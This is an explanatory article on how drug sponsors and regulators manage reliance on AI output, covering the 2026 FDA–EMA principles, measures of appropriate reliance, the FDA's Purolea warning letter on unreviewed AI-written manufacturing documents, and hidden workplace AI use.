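# Managing Reliance on AI in Drug Development and Regulatory Review

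## Who uses AI in drug development and who answers for the result

Drug companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict how patients will respond to a treatment, sort reports of side effects, analyse trial data and draft the documents they send to regulators. Medicines regulators use it to search and summarise those documents. In both cases, people and firms are still the legal decision-makers and answer for their decisions. Managing reliance on AI means deciding how far those decisions may depend on a model's output, recording that choice, and checking later that people have kept to it.

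Relying on an AI output here means letting it change or settle a decision without redoing the work behind it. A physician who signs a model's summary of a hospital stay without opening the hospital record has relied on the summary, while one who reads the whole record first and then glances at the summary has hardly relied on it. Since 16 November 2026, the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has used "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in new public documents, following a presidential order. The FDA says the change creates no new requirements for companies.

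### The path of a drug and the people who decide

A new drug starts in the laboratory, where scientists test candidate compounds in cells and animals. The sponsor, the company or body responsible for a clinical trial or a drug application, chooses which compound to develop further. Before giving it to people in the United States, the sponsor sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). FDA staff can stop the trial from starting if they find the risk unreasonable, and an ethics committee must also approve the plan.

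Trials in people usually run in three phases. Phase 1 is small, often enrols healthy volunteers, and serves mainly to find a safe dose. In Phase 2 the sponsor looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and in Phase 3 it tests in a larger group whether the benefit is real. An investigator, normally a physician, runs the trial at each hospital or clinic. The investigator decides whether each patient may join, looks after the participants, and reports serious adverse events to the sponsor. These are deaths, hospital admissions and other grave medical events, whether or not the drug caused them. The sponsor's physicians then judge whether the drug may have caused the event and whether the sponsor must report it to the regulator at once. Many sponsors hire contract research organisations (CROs) to do part of this work.

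After each trial, the sponsor writes a clinical study report. It submits the reports in an application with the laboratory and manufacturing data, and the regulator assesses the drug's quality, safety and efficacy and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. In the United States, the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the application and the European Commission grants the authorisation.

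Decisions continue after approval. At the manufacturer, a quality unit has legal authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches. The company also keeps collecting reports of side effects from doctors and patients, which is called pharmacovigilance. The regulator can change the drug's label or take the drug off the market.

### What the AI produces

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page for industry, defines AI broadly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.

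A drug sponsor may use AI to predict from a patient's first scans and blood tests how quickly the disease will advance, then use the prediction to choose whom to enrol in a trial. Gabriel Innes, who works on AI policy at the FDA, named patient selection, outcome prediction and safety monitoring after approval among the main uses of AI in drug applications, as Eglovitch reported in *FDA officials* (2025).

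An AI model may classify incoming side-effect reports as serious or not serious, and the label determines how soon a person looks at each report. A large part of pharmacovigilance is finding rare events. AI models find patterns well, but "they are not good at finding rare events", the FDA adviser Hussein Ezzeldin told a conference panel (Eglovitch, *DIA*, 2026).

The AI's output may also be a summary, such as a two-page digest of a long study report for a regulator's reviewer, or a draft of a document that a person will edit and sign. Drafts and summaries are harder to score than predictions. People can later check whether a patient's disease advanced as the model forecast, but a draft has no single correct version, and nothing in its text shows that a fact is missing.

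Suppose a company has finished a large trial and uses a language model to draft 2,000 patient safety narratives from the trial data for its clinical study report. Each narrative briefly describes one participant's serious adverse event, covering who the patient was, what doses they took and when, what happened, how doctors treated it and how it ended. Medical writers check and edit the drafts, physicians sign them off, and the company sends the finished narratives to the regulator with the report. Now suppose one participant went into hospital with liver injury nine days after a dose increase. If the draft gives the correct date of the injury but omits the dose increase, every sentence is true, but a reader will find it harder to suspect the drug.

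### How common this is

The most careful industry figures come from a survey of 302 people conducted between May and August 2024 by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university research group. It covered 36 activities in planning trials, running them and preparing submissions. Schoeberl, Hunt and colleagues (2025) report in *The Adoption and Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that on average 36.9% of the sample was not using AI, 30.3% was starting or piloting it, 22.1% had partly implemented it and 10.7% had fully implemented it. "Fully" meant using AI in most trials through a repeatable process.

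Adoption varies considerably by task. *New Insights On the Impact of AI-Enabled Solutions*, by the centre's director, Getz (2025), reports that 48% of sponsors and CROs had partly or fully implemented AI for patient narratives, and 32% for writing clinical study reports. The invented company's project was therefore already ordinary in 2024. Two-thirds of the same organisations had low confidence in the accuracy and quality of the data behind the tools. The respondents came from only 79 companies, an average of nearly four per company, so companies with several respondents may be overrepresented in the percentages.

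The newer surveys come mostly from firms with a commercial interest in the subject. CenterWatch (2025), part of the trial-services company WCG, surveyed 444 people in September and October 2025. It found that 52% of sponsors had begun to implement AI, but only 21% used it regularly in several areas or more extensively. Among the hospitals and clinics that run trials, the corresponding shares were 39% and 9%. Medidata, which makes trial software, reports in *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (2026) that a third of organisations were using AI in at least a few of their trials and the rest were exploring or piloting it. It also reports that 82% had been using AI in trial operations for 18 months or less. Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain* describes a survey of 157 pharmaceutical professionals by the analytics firm GlobalData,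 in which 34% had AI in place for specific functions and another 25% were piloting it.

These surveys define use differently and reached different people, so their results can't be read as a trend. Across them, roughly a fifth to a third of organisations had moved past pilots. All of them probably undercount individual use, because a manager describing what the organisation has implemented may not know that a colleague pastes results tables into a public chatbot.

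Regulators are also seeing AI use grow. The FDA's drug centre counted more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, and Innes put the total above 1,000 by October 2025, including 248 INDs in 2024. These counts track AI as a component of the submission, so they are a poor guide to how many documents a model helped to write.

Companies say they adopt AI mainly to save time, and they report large savings in drafting. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (2026), a paper on the evidence for such tools, collects several of these figures. Pfizer reported producing first drafts of study reports 40% faster. Merck reported that a first draft with full human review took 80 hours instead of 180 and had half as many errors. Novo Nordisk reported a reduction from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. According to the paper, every figure comes from a company that uses or sells the tool, and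 no independent group has replicated any of them.

Getz gives a much smaller figure for study reports, a saving of about 10% of the usual time. This may be partly because writing the first draft is only one stage. Certara, which sells regulatory writing software, says writing normally takes 120 hours spread over four weeks, and that it takes 83 days to get from closing the trial database to an approved report. On those figures, even an instant draft would save only about a third of the calendar time. People spend much of the rest reading, checking and approving the report, and a company that wants to go faster still will be tempted to cut that work.

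### Who answers

None of this changes who is legally responsible. US trial regulations let a sponsor transfer duties to a CRO in writing, and the CRO then answers to the FDA for the duties it has accepted. A sponsor cannot transfer a duty to software, because software cannot accept an obligation or face a penalty. The same is true of the investigator's duty to participants and the quality unit's authority over batches. If one of the 2,000 narratives misstates a dose, the sponsor is responsible for sending the regulator an incorrect narrative, whether a person or software wrote the first draft.

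FDA officials describe their own work in similar terms. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, they speak of a "human in the lead" and say that AI is not making regulatory decisions today.

This kind of responsibility determines who must correct an error and who bears the consequences, but it does much less to prevent the error. A physician's signature on 2,000 narratives identifies who answers for them, but is weak evidence that the physician checked any one of them against the patient's record.

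### The principles of January 2026

On 14 January 2026 the FDA and EMA jointly issued ten principles for sponsors to consider when they use AI, as Al-Faruque reported in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (2026). In condensed form, EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) are these:

1. Human-centric design: development and use in line with ethical and human-centred values.
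2. A risk-based approach: validation, risk mitigation and oversight in proportion to the context of use and the model risk.
3. Adherence to standards: legal, ethical, technical, scientific, cybersecurity and regulatory, including GxP, the family of "good practice" rules for laboratories, trials and manufacturing.
4. A clear context of use: a defined role and scope for the AI.
5. Multidisciplinary expertise: people who know the technology and people who know the task, throughout the technology's life.
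6. Data governance and documentation: traceable records of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions, with protection for sensitive data.
7. Good model design: sound software engineering and suitable data, with attention to whether people can interpret and explain the results.
8. Risk-based performance assessment: tests of the complete system, including the interaction between people and AI.
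9. Life cycle management: scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation, for instance when new data drift away from the data used to build the model.
10. Clear, essential information: plain language for users and patients about what the AI is for, how well it performs and where its limits lie.

These principles are not binding and carry no deadline or penalty of their own. The FDA says industry "can consider" them, and the two agencies present them as a foundation for later standards and guidelines. The FDA's more detailed guidance on AI in regulatory decisions has been a draft since January 2025 and would not bind companies either. According to Eglovitch (2026), the agency was still working through more than 1,400 comments on the draft in June 2026, and officials said industry had asked above all for practical examples.

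The principles also do not specify who has to do what. Their wording makes the technology the subject ("AI technologies adhere to relevant legal, ethical, technical" standards) and mentions no sponsor, investigator or quality unit. Principle 3 fills this gap indirectly, because if existing law and GxP apply to work done with AI, so do the duties they already place on particular people and firms.

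For reliance, the fourth principle comes first in practice, because nobody can judge whether people rely too much on an AI without knowing what it is supposed to do. "Helps with narratives" is too vague to test. The invented company would need a narrower context of use, in which the model turns structured trial data into a chronological account, a medical writer checks that account against the data, and the model offers no opinion on whether the drug caused the event. A physician who later accepts a sentence about causation from the draft would then clearly be going beyond the approved use.

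The second principle ties the amount of oversight to that context and to model risk, which depends on how much the AI's evidence counts relative to other evidence on the question and how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. A model that drafts accounts of deaths in a trial should get more scrutiny than one that suggests headings for a training manual. A company that demands full review of everything will waste its reviewers' attention on low-risk output such as those headings.

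The eighth principle bears most directly on reliance and is probably the easiest to neglect. A supplier can measure the accuracy of a model alone in a day, using a fixed set of documents, but the regulator sees narratives that a model drafted, a writer edited and a physician signed. Suppose the company buys a new model that makes half as many errors, and the writers notice the improvement and start to skim. The finished narratives could be no better than before, or worse, even though a test of the model alone would show an improvement. Testing the complete system means giving drafts to writers and physicians under ordinary deadlines and counting the errors that remain in the finished narratives.

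The principles may not cover drafting tools, since EMA defines AI for this purpose as technology used "to generate or analyse evidence". A model that only corrects grammar presumably does neither, but one that selects which facts about a patient reach the regulator comes close enough that a cautious sponsor would apply the principles anyway.

Yusuke Inoue's *Human-in-the-loop reconsidered* (2026), a policy article in *Global Health & Medicine*, starts from the same ten principles. Inoue argues that they matter because they move beyond "AI exceptionalism". He says an organisation should assess each use of AI by its context, purpose and potential impact, rather than ban or permit AI across the board. He identifies two organisational risks. One is shadow use, in which AI involvement is not sufficiently visible, documented or reviewed. The writer with the public chatbot is a simple example, because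 an organisation cannot apply principles about validation or oversight to a use that nobody has reported.

The other is reliance management. Inoue argues that some reliance is inevitable once AI is part of research and regulatory work, and that the task is to keep it conscious, proportionate and reviewable, with meaningful human oversight. He treats overreliance and the loss of skills as risks of managing reliance badly, and he wants people to keep the practical ability to question, verify, escalate or set aside what the AI produces. It is easy to accept that some reliance is inevitable for the 2,000 narratives. If the writers and physicians rebuilt every account from the original records, the company would gain almost nothing from the model, so choosing to use it means choosing to rely on it for something.

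## When reliance on AI is unavoidable and when it is excessive

People often confuse reliance with trust and with use. The invented company has to separate the three before it can decide what to rely on its model for.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of trust from earlier research on automation. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Either can occur without the other. A bank customer may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. A physician may dislike the narrative tool but sign its drafts unread because a submission is due soon.

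People's ratings of their own reliance on AI are poor predictors of how much they actually rely on it. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who rated their reliance higher followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A company that surveys its medical writers about their reliance on an AI tool will therefore learn rather little about how many drafts they accept unchecked.

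A person can use an AI output without relying on it, if the output doesn't affect their work. For example, one writer might generate a draft, find it clumsy, and write the narrative from the data tables, while another accepts the draft after changing two commas. The software's usage log shows one use for each writer, but only the second relied on the AI. If the model later proves faulty, the company will have to reopen the second narrative but not the first.

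### The argument that some reliance is inevitable

Inoue argues that some reliance on AI is inevitable once an organisation has integrated it into its workflows, because later work starts from the AI's output, there is more output than people could redo, and redoing all of it would remove the reason for having the AI.

When a model sorts side-effect reports by seriousness, the safety physician who reviews them can't judge the ones she hasn't read, so she has to rely on the model's order unless she reads the whole queue. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. That is true of the physician but not of her employer, which chose to have the model sort the reports first and could instead have people sort them and then use the model to look for ones they misplaced.

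Hiroki Naito argues that people remain legally liable but have a biological limit on how much they can process, and that economic pressure drives AI output past that limit, leaving human oversight in name only. How soon an organisation reaches the limit depends on the task. Suppose it takes two hours to rebuild one narrative from the patient's records. All 2,000 would take 4,000 hours, or ten writers working for ten weeks. That is expensive but possible, and companies wrote narratives by hand before they had language models. In this case, the volume exceeds only what the company is willing to pay for before its deadline. The claim that the volume exceeds human capacity is much stronger for searches across millions of pages, which no team would have attempted by hand. AI also adds to the volume, since a company that can draft ten versions of a document at almost no cost may well do so.

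The premise about redoing the work holds almost by definition for drafts that staff rebuild from scratch, but checking a draft takes less work than rebuilding it. Merck's reported saving on first drafts, for example, already allowed for full human review. Such a review reduces what people take from the model on faith but doesn't eliminate it. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before putting them into effect. Reviewing and approving an output still involves less than redoing it.

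AI can also be useful when people do all the work themselves. A physician can judge from the record whether the drug caused an event, and only then look at what the model has flagged. If it has flagged a dose increase that she missed, she can confirm the increase in the dosing record and revise her judgment based on that record. She saves no time, but she misses fewer facts. Reliance is therefore unavoidable where the purpose of the AI is speed, as it is for most companies.

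An organisation can still refuse to use AI for a particular decision, however widely it has adopted the technology. Inoue's case-by-case approach allows this. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 narratives describe deaths. The company could have its writers prepare those 60 from the records, which would take 120 hours, and use the model for the other 1,940. AI might still have influenced the 60, because a contractor may already have used it to code the medical events in the trial data. But the company would not be using the model to decide what to tell the regulator about a death.

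An organisation that adopts AI to save labour will rely on it for some of its work, but that does not mean it must rely on AI for any particular decision. If an AI-drafted patient narrative misstates how the patient died, the organisation cannot adequately explain the error by saying it had no choice but to use AI.

### Three tests for excessive reliance

Inoue asks that reliance on AI be conscious, proportionate and reviewable. The questions below, one for each term, are an interpretation of what they mean for a particular decision. Reliance that fails any one of these questions is excessive, even if the output happens to be correct.

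**Reliance is conscious when the decision-maker knows that AI contributed.** A physician who receives a tidy patient narrative from a medical writer may not know that a model drafted it. Knowing that the company "uses AI for narratives" helps her only a little. She needs to know that the model selected which of the patient's forty laboratory results to mention, so that she can suspect a result was left out for no medical reason.

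**Reliance is proportionate when the evidence for this use supports the weight given to the output.** Suppose the company has compared 300 AI drafts with the patients' records and found the dates and doses correct in nearly all of them. That result supports accepting a date after a light check, but not treating a draft as complete, because the company did not check for omissions. A supplier's accuracy score on news articles would not support either one.

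A good result also doesn't show whether reliance was excessive. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) distinguishes reliance for which the user has adequate grounds from reliance that the system merely induces. A user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence, or because the interface encouraged deference. A long run of correct narratives therefore doesn't show that the physicians were right to sign them unread. People can also rely on a model too little, as the writer does when rebuilding every date from the records despite the comparison of 300 drafts.

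**A decision is reviewable if a competent person could check the AI's output and reverse the decision.** That person needs access to the sources, enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, time to look, and authority to act before the harm is done. Karnatak and colleagues argue that the system must make it practical for the user to find the evidence behind a claim and contest the claim. They add that citations alone do not achieve this. For example, few physicians will follow up a reference to a 900-page data listing on the evening before a deadline.

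An organisation can pass two of these tests and fail the other. Suppose the company tells its physicians exactly what the model does and has tested it for omissions as well as wrong dates, so the weight they give the drafts is justified. But the physicians' access to the trial database expires the day before the narratives reach them. Their reliance is conscious and proportionate, yet a physician who doubts a narrative cannot check it. The company could fix this problem by extending the access, but would not have found it by testing the model further.

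Reliance can also be excessive when it is conscious and reviewable but out of proportion to the evidence. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* argues that language models that sort research proposals for ethics committees depend on observable stand-ins for ethical principles, and that these match the principles imperfectly. For example, a committee might know that a model has sorted its proposals and be able to recall any of them for full discussion. But if the model sends a proposal to quick review whenever the consent form has all the standard headings, the committee is giving the sorting more weight than the evidence supports, unless someone has shown that those headings indicate that participants will understand the risks.

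### The Purolea warning letter

FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2 April 2026) describes a case of excessive reliance on AI. The agency uses warning letters to notify a firm of significant violations and to say that it may take legal action if the firm does not correct them.

Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. They saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outside when open. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes. It had also not properly tested ingredients, including some at high risk of a type of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings worldwide.

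The owner told the investigators that she had used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA regulations. The agents had produced drug product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. Nobody had reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with good manufacturing practice. The FDA cited this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The quality unit had also failed to ensure that the firm established or followed procedures, reviewed batch records before releasing drugs, and had adequate production controls.

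The investigators also found that Purolea had not carried out process validation before distributing its drugs. Process validation means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process consistently yields a product that meets its specifications. The FDA requires it under 21 CFR 211.100. When the investigators told the owner about the requirement, she said she had not known of it because the AI agent had never told her. The FDA gave this exchange as its example of overreliance.

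Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an "authorized human representative" of the quality unit must review and clear any output. The FDA based this demand on the two regulations and on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a drug counts as adulterated if its manufacture does not conform to good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

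The owner's reliance was conscious, since she described it to the investigators herself. It was not proportionate, because the letter records no evidence that the agents' output was fit for purpose. A competent person could have checked the documents, but Purolea seems not to have had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes the lawyer Kalie Richardson, who reads the letter as an objection to the missing review rather than to AI drafting. Richardson thinks nobody at the firm knew enough about manufacturing rules to see that the AI was wrong.

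Reviewing the documents more carefully might not have revealed the missing process validation. A reviewer could have corrected every false statement in the agents' procedures, and the firm still would not have validated its process, because no procedure mentioned validation. Hubmayr also points out in *What You're Not Told by AI* that a professional-looking procedure can omit something this basic without any sign that it is missing. The owner wrongly took the absence of a warning about process validation to mean that it was not required.

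To find such a gap, a reviewer has to start from a source other than the document. At Purolea, that meant going through the regulations and checking how the firm had met each requirement. For the liver injury narrative, it means going down the patient's dosing record and looking for each change in the draft. A physician who does this will quickly find the missing dose increase, but could reread the draft many times without noticing it. Whether the human clearance the FDA demands catches such gaps therefore depends heavily on who does it. An authorised person who knew no more about the regulations than the owner would probably have cleared the same documents.

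The letter also describes a much older kind of unsupported reliance. Purolea accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report the suppliers' own test results, without establishing that those results were reliable. US rules let a manufacturer use such certificates in place of much of its own ingredient testing if it performs at least one identity test and validates the supplier's results at appropriate intervals. This conditional reliance is a useful model for how companies can handle AI output.

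Purolea's was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, and the first to cite inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing, according to Hubmayr. The earlier letters concerned AI as a product, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). In those cases, the FDA was asking whether an AI system was a medical device under its oversight. For example, FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025) and *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025) went to firms that marketed AI software for screening or diagnosis without the necessary approval. Purolea's letter was the first about a company's use of AI as a tool for its own compliance.

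*The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), by the regulatory data vendor Global Key Solutions, reviewed five FDA documents that mention AI. Its count is probably higher because its search also covered inspection reports. In all five, the reference to AI was one of eight or nine observations and appeared alongside more serious violations. Purolea could well have received a warning letter for its insects and untested ingredients even if it had not used AI. The case is therefore good evidence of how the FDA assigns responsibility, but weak evidence of how much harm reliance on AI causes.

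### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

The three tests identify excessive reliance, but they do not measure how well a person distinguishes good AI output from bad. Schemmer and colleagues measure this by having a person decide a case alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. They exclude every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, because an unchanged answer does not reveal which of the two the person relied on. The remaining cases give two ratios:

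- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose a safety physician labels side-effect reports as serious or not serious, then sees a model's label for each. In 20 reports she is wrong and the model is right, and she switches to the model's label in 15, so her RAIR is 15/20 = 0.75. In another 10 she is right and the model is wrong, and she keeps her label in 4, so her RSR is 4/10 = 0.40. She accepts most of the model's correct labels, but she also gives up her own correct label in 6 of the 10 reports where the model is wrong.

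Her final label is right in 19 of the 30 disagreements. It would have been right in 20 if she had always adopted the model's label. This makes it hard to say whether she relies on the model too much or too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses following the AI too often or too rarely with following it in the wrong cases.

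Their distinction helps explain the physician's errors. She followed the model in 21 of the 30 disagreements (70%), correctly in 15 and mistakenly in 6. If the reports contained enough information to settle every label, a perfect judge would have followed it in 20 (67%), so her overall level of reliance is almost ideal. A perfect judge required to follow the model 21 times would make one error. The physician made 11, and the other ten come from switching on the wrong reports. Someone who switched at random in 70% of the disagreements would be right in 17 on average, and she was right in 19, only slightly better than chance. Telling her to rely on the model less would not help much, because what she needs is a better way to tell which labels are wrong.

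Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was right for half of the 16 reviews each person saw. Without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, so people mostly kept their own answers, whether right or wrong. When the researchers highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, RAIR rose to about 39%. The drop in RSR, to about 69%, was small enough to be chance. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone.

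A later paper, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), found that explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that highlighted features of the case, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. A single accuracy score could have hidden both effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made no measurable difference to how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them). Explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice in any of these three experiments.

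The two ratios require a judgement that the person recorded before seeing the AI output. Without one, nobody can tell whether a physician who signed a correct narrative recognised that it was correct or simply accepted it. In drafting work, physicians usually record no such judgement because they see the draft first.

The ratios also require a known right answer. The hotel experiment had one because crowd workers had written the fake reviews to order. The question of whether a drug caused one patient's liver injury often has no known right answer, and two good writers could produce different but equally acceptable narratives of the injury. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used these measures on classification tasks with fixed answers, and that text from generative AI often has no fixed answer. In 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, the participants were lay people or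 crowd workers, so the results may not apply to physicians working in their own field.

A company can still apply the method to part of its work. It could have physicians assess a sample of cases from the records before they see the drafts, then score only items with a definite answer, such as whether the narrative includes every dose change. The measure would not cover judgements about causation.

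Neither ratio counts cases in which the physician and the model agree from the start. If both miss a dose increase, the ratios omit the error, even though the model's agreement may have discouraged the physician from looking again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreement with an AI's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning.

### How regulators rely on one another

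Medicines regulators had a formal practice called reliance before they used language models. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) supports it as a general principle. Under the definition Sillo (2024) presented for the WHO, a regulator practises reliance when it "takes into account and gives significant weight to assessments" by another regulator or trusted institution. A small country's regulator might use the EMA's assessment of a cancer drug instead of analysing the trial data again. It would still confirm that the product is the same, consider whether the conclusions hold for its own patients, and make its own decision.

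The WHO recommends that regulators rely on each other's assessments because they have limited staff and expertise. An authority that does not repeat a foreign assessment can spend more time on work that nobody else can do for it, such as monitoring side effects in its own population and inspecting local manufacturers. IMDRF (2026), the international forum of medical device regulators, likewise describes reliance as a way to use the work of "trusted partners" when resources are short.

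A regulator that relies on another regulator's assessment remains responsible for its own decision. IFPMA's *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization* (2025), from the international drug industry association, quotes the WHO's statement that reliance does not mean "outsourcing of regulatory mandates". Likewise, a sponsor that uses AI is responsible for the result even though it has not repeated the work. Under the WHO's approach, reliance need not be a lapse, because a regulator can choose it openly, give reasons for it, and decline it for a particular product.

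Relying on a model differs from relying on the EMA in several ways, beginning with accountability. The EMA has a legal mandate, and its assessors can answer questions about their report. A model has no duties, and although its supplier may have contractual duties to the company, the supplier has not assessed the patient or the drug.

A regulator relying on another regulator also usually has more existing evidence to go on than a company relying on a language model. The WHO has replaced the loose label "stringent regulatory authority" with a list of authorities whose performance it has evaluated, so a small regulator can choose one with an established record. A company that wants a language model to draft narratives will usually have to produce most of the evidence for the model's reliability itself, and may have to do so again when the supplier changes the model.

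The most important difference is what a reader can infer from an omission. If the EMA's assessment of a drug raises no concern about the liver, another regulator can reasonably infer that the assessors looked for liver damage, because examining the drug's safety is part of their job. If an AI summary of the same application does not mention the liver, the reader can infer very little until someone has measured how often such summaries omit liver findings.

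## Finding out where AI is used and recording what was relied on

Measuring how often AI summaries omit liver findings requires knowing which summaries a model wrote. Every later step in managing reliance also depends on knowing where AI was used. AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again* quotes a passage of the FDA's warning letter in which the account of the AI agents at Purolea rests on what the owner told investigators. If she had said nothing, the investigators would still have found poor procedures, but they would have had little reason to ask what else the agents had written.

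Inoue's definition of shadow use includes undisclosed use of approved tools as well as use of forbidden ones. For example, a medical writer might use the company's approved narrative tool and not tell the physician who signs the result that AI was involved. Most surveys would miss this case because their questions are about banned tools or secrecy towards employers.

### How much AI use stays hidden

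The broadest evidence comes from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), an anonymous survey that included more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Among employees who use AI, 61% reported having avoided revealing their use at work, with 19% doing so rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. More than half (56%) reported having used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

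Narrower questions produce much lower figures. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten of the 25,000 UK workers Deloitte surveyed had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. That is roughly 15% of AI users, since 63% of the workers had used AI at work. But three months earlier, Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) described a survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. The gap is probably due to the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents, so no single percentage deserves much weight.

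Workers may be concealing their AI use less. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that, among 2,037 US workers, the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. However, people under-report what might embarrass them. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people reported up to 40% less AI use for themselves than for others. Part of that gap may be double counting, since several people can report the same colleague.

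The life sciences figures on unauthorised AI use are high, but the evidence is weak. In a survey commissioned by Sapio Sciences (2026), which sells laboratory software, 77% of scientists said they used unauthorised public AI tools in their lab work. Nearly 45% did so through personal accounts, though it is unclear whether that is a share of those users or of the whole sample. Sapio blames the limits of existing laboratory systems, so a high figure helps its business. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of US hospitals and health systems, where many trial records begin, 40% of respondents had come across an unauthorised AI tool and nearly 20% had used one (Library Learning Space, 2026). Neither survey concerns the people who write and sign regulatory documents. If the invented company has 40 writers and physicians working on its narratives, a rate of 10% would mean four people and a rate of 60% would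 mean 24, and the company needs to check for unauthorised use in either case.

### Why people do not mention it

Nearly a third of workers surveyed by the software company Ivanti hid their AI use from their employer. The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that they liked having a "secret advantage" over colleagues, and 30% feared for their jobs (Fortune, 2025). EMARKETER's *AI at work* adds that 30% expected their bosses to give them more work if AI saved them time.

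Workers who expect others to think less of them for using AI are often right. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people and found that AI users both expect and receive lower ratings of their competence and motivation. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran thirteen experiments and found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less across a range of jobs.

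The penalty for disclosing AI use can be large. In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 961 US workers rated the same email from the same hypothetical colleague, with or without a note that AI had helped. The note made them 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Participants whose own teams celebrate AI hardly rated the colleague as lazier, which Atlassian takes as proof that culture is the remedy. But the researchers did not assign people to teams, and those who work in such teams may have liked AI to begin with. In Atlassian's separate survey of 1,006 workers, nearly 80% said they were open about their AI use, so the penalty evidently does not stop everyone from disclosing it.

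Employers also give staff reasons to use AI without approval. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says staff often turn to unauthorised tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs or because policies are unclear or too restrictive, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'*. A writer with a deadline in two weeks will be tempted to skip an approval process that takes four months. Some of the blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) kept using AI in secret at companies that prohibited it, because it made ordinary tasks accessible to them.

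Other people don't report using AI because they don't realise they are using it. ACRP's *Responsible Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Research Professionals* cites a 2023 survey in which a third to a half of Americans did not recognise AI in everyday services such as spam filters. A software update may add a "summarise" button to a program that the company approved years ago. A writer who uses the button but thinks of it as part of the word processor will honestly answer no when a manager asks whether she uses AI.

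### What an organisation can do

A company has five main ways to bring this use into view or reduce it.

| Response | What it catches or prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Use by people who follow rules | Personal phones and accounts; AI inside permitted software | Lost benefits, and staff who stop asking questions |
| Approved tools | Use by people who only wanted a tool that works | Tasks the tool does badly; what people do with the output | Licences, testing and supplier checks |
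| Disclosure without penalty | Private use, and how much of the output survived editing | People who fear their colleagues' opinion; AI they have not noticed | Forgiving past breaches; managers' time |
| Technical logging | Connections to known AI services; installed tools | Personal devices; whether anyone relied on the output | Staff privacy, and false alarms to investigate |
| Questions to contractors | AI use before the work reaches the company | False or ignorant answers; subcontractors | Negotiation and audits |

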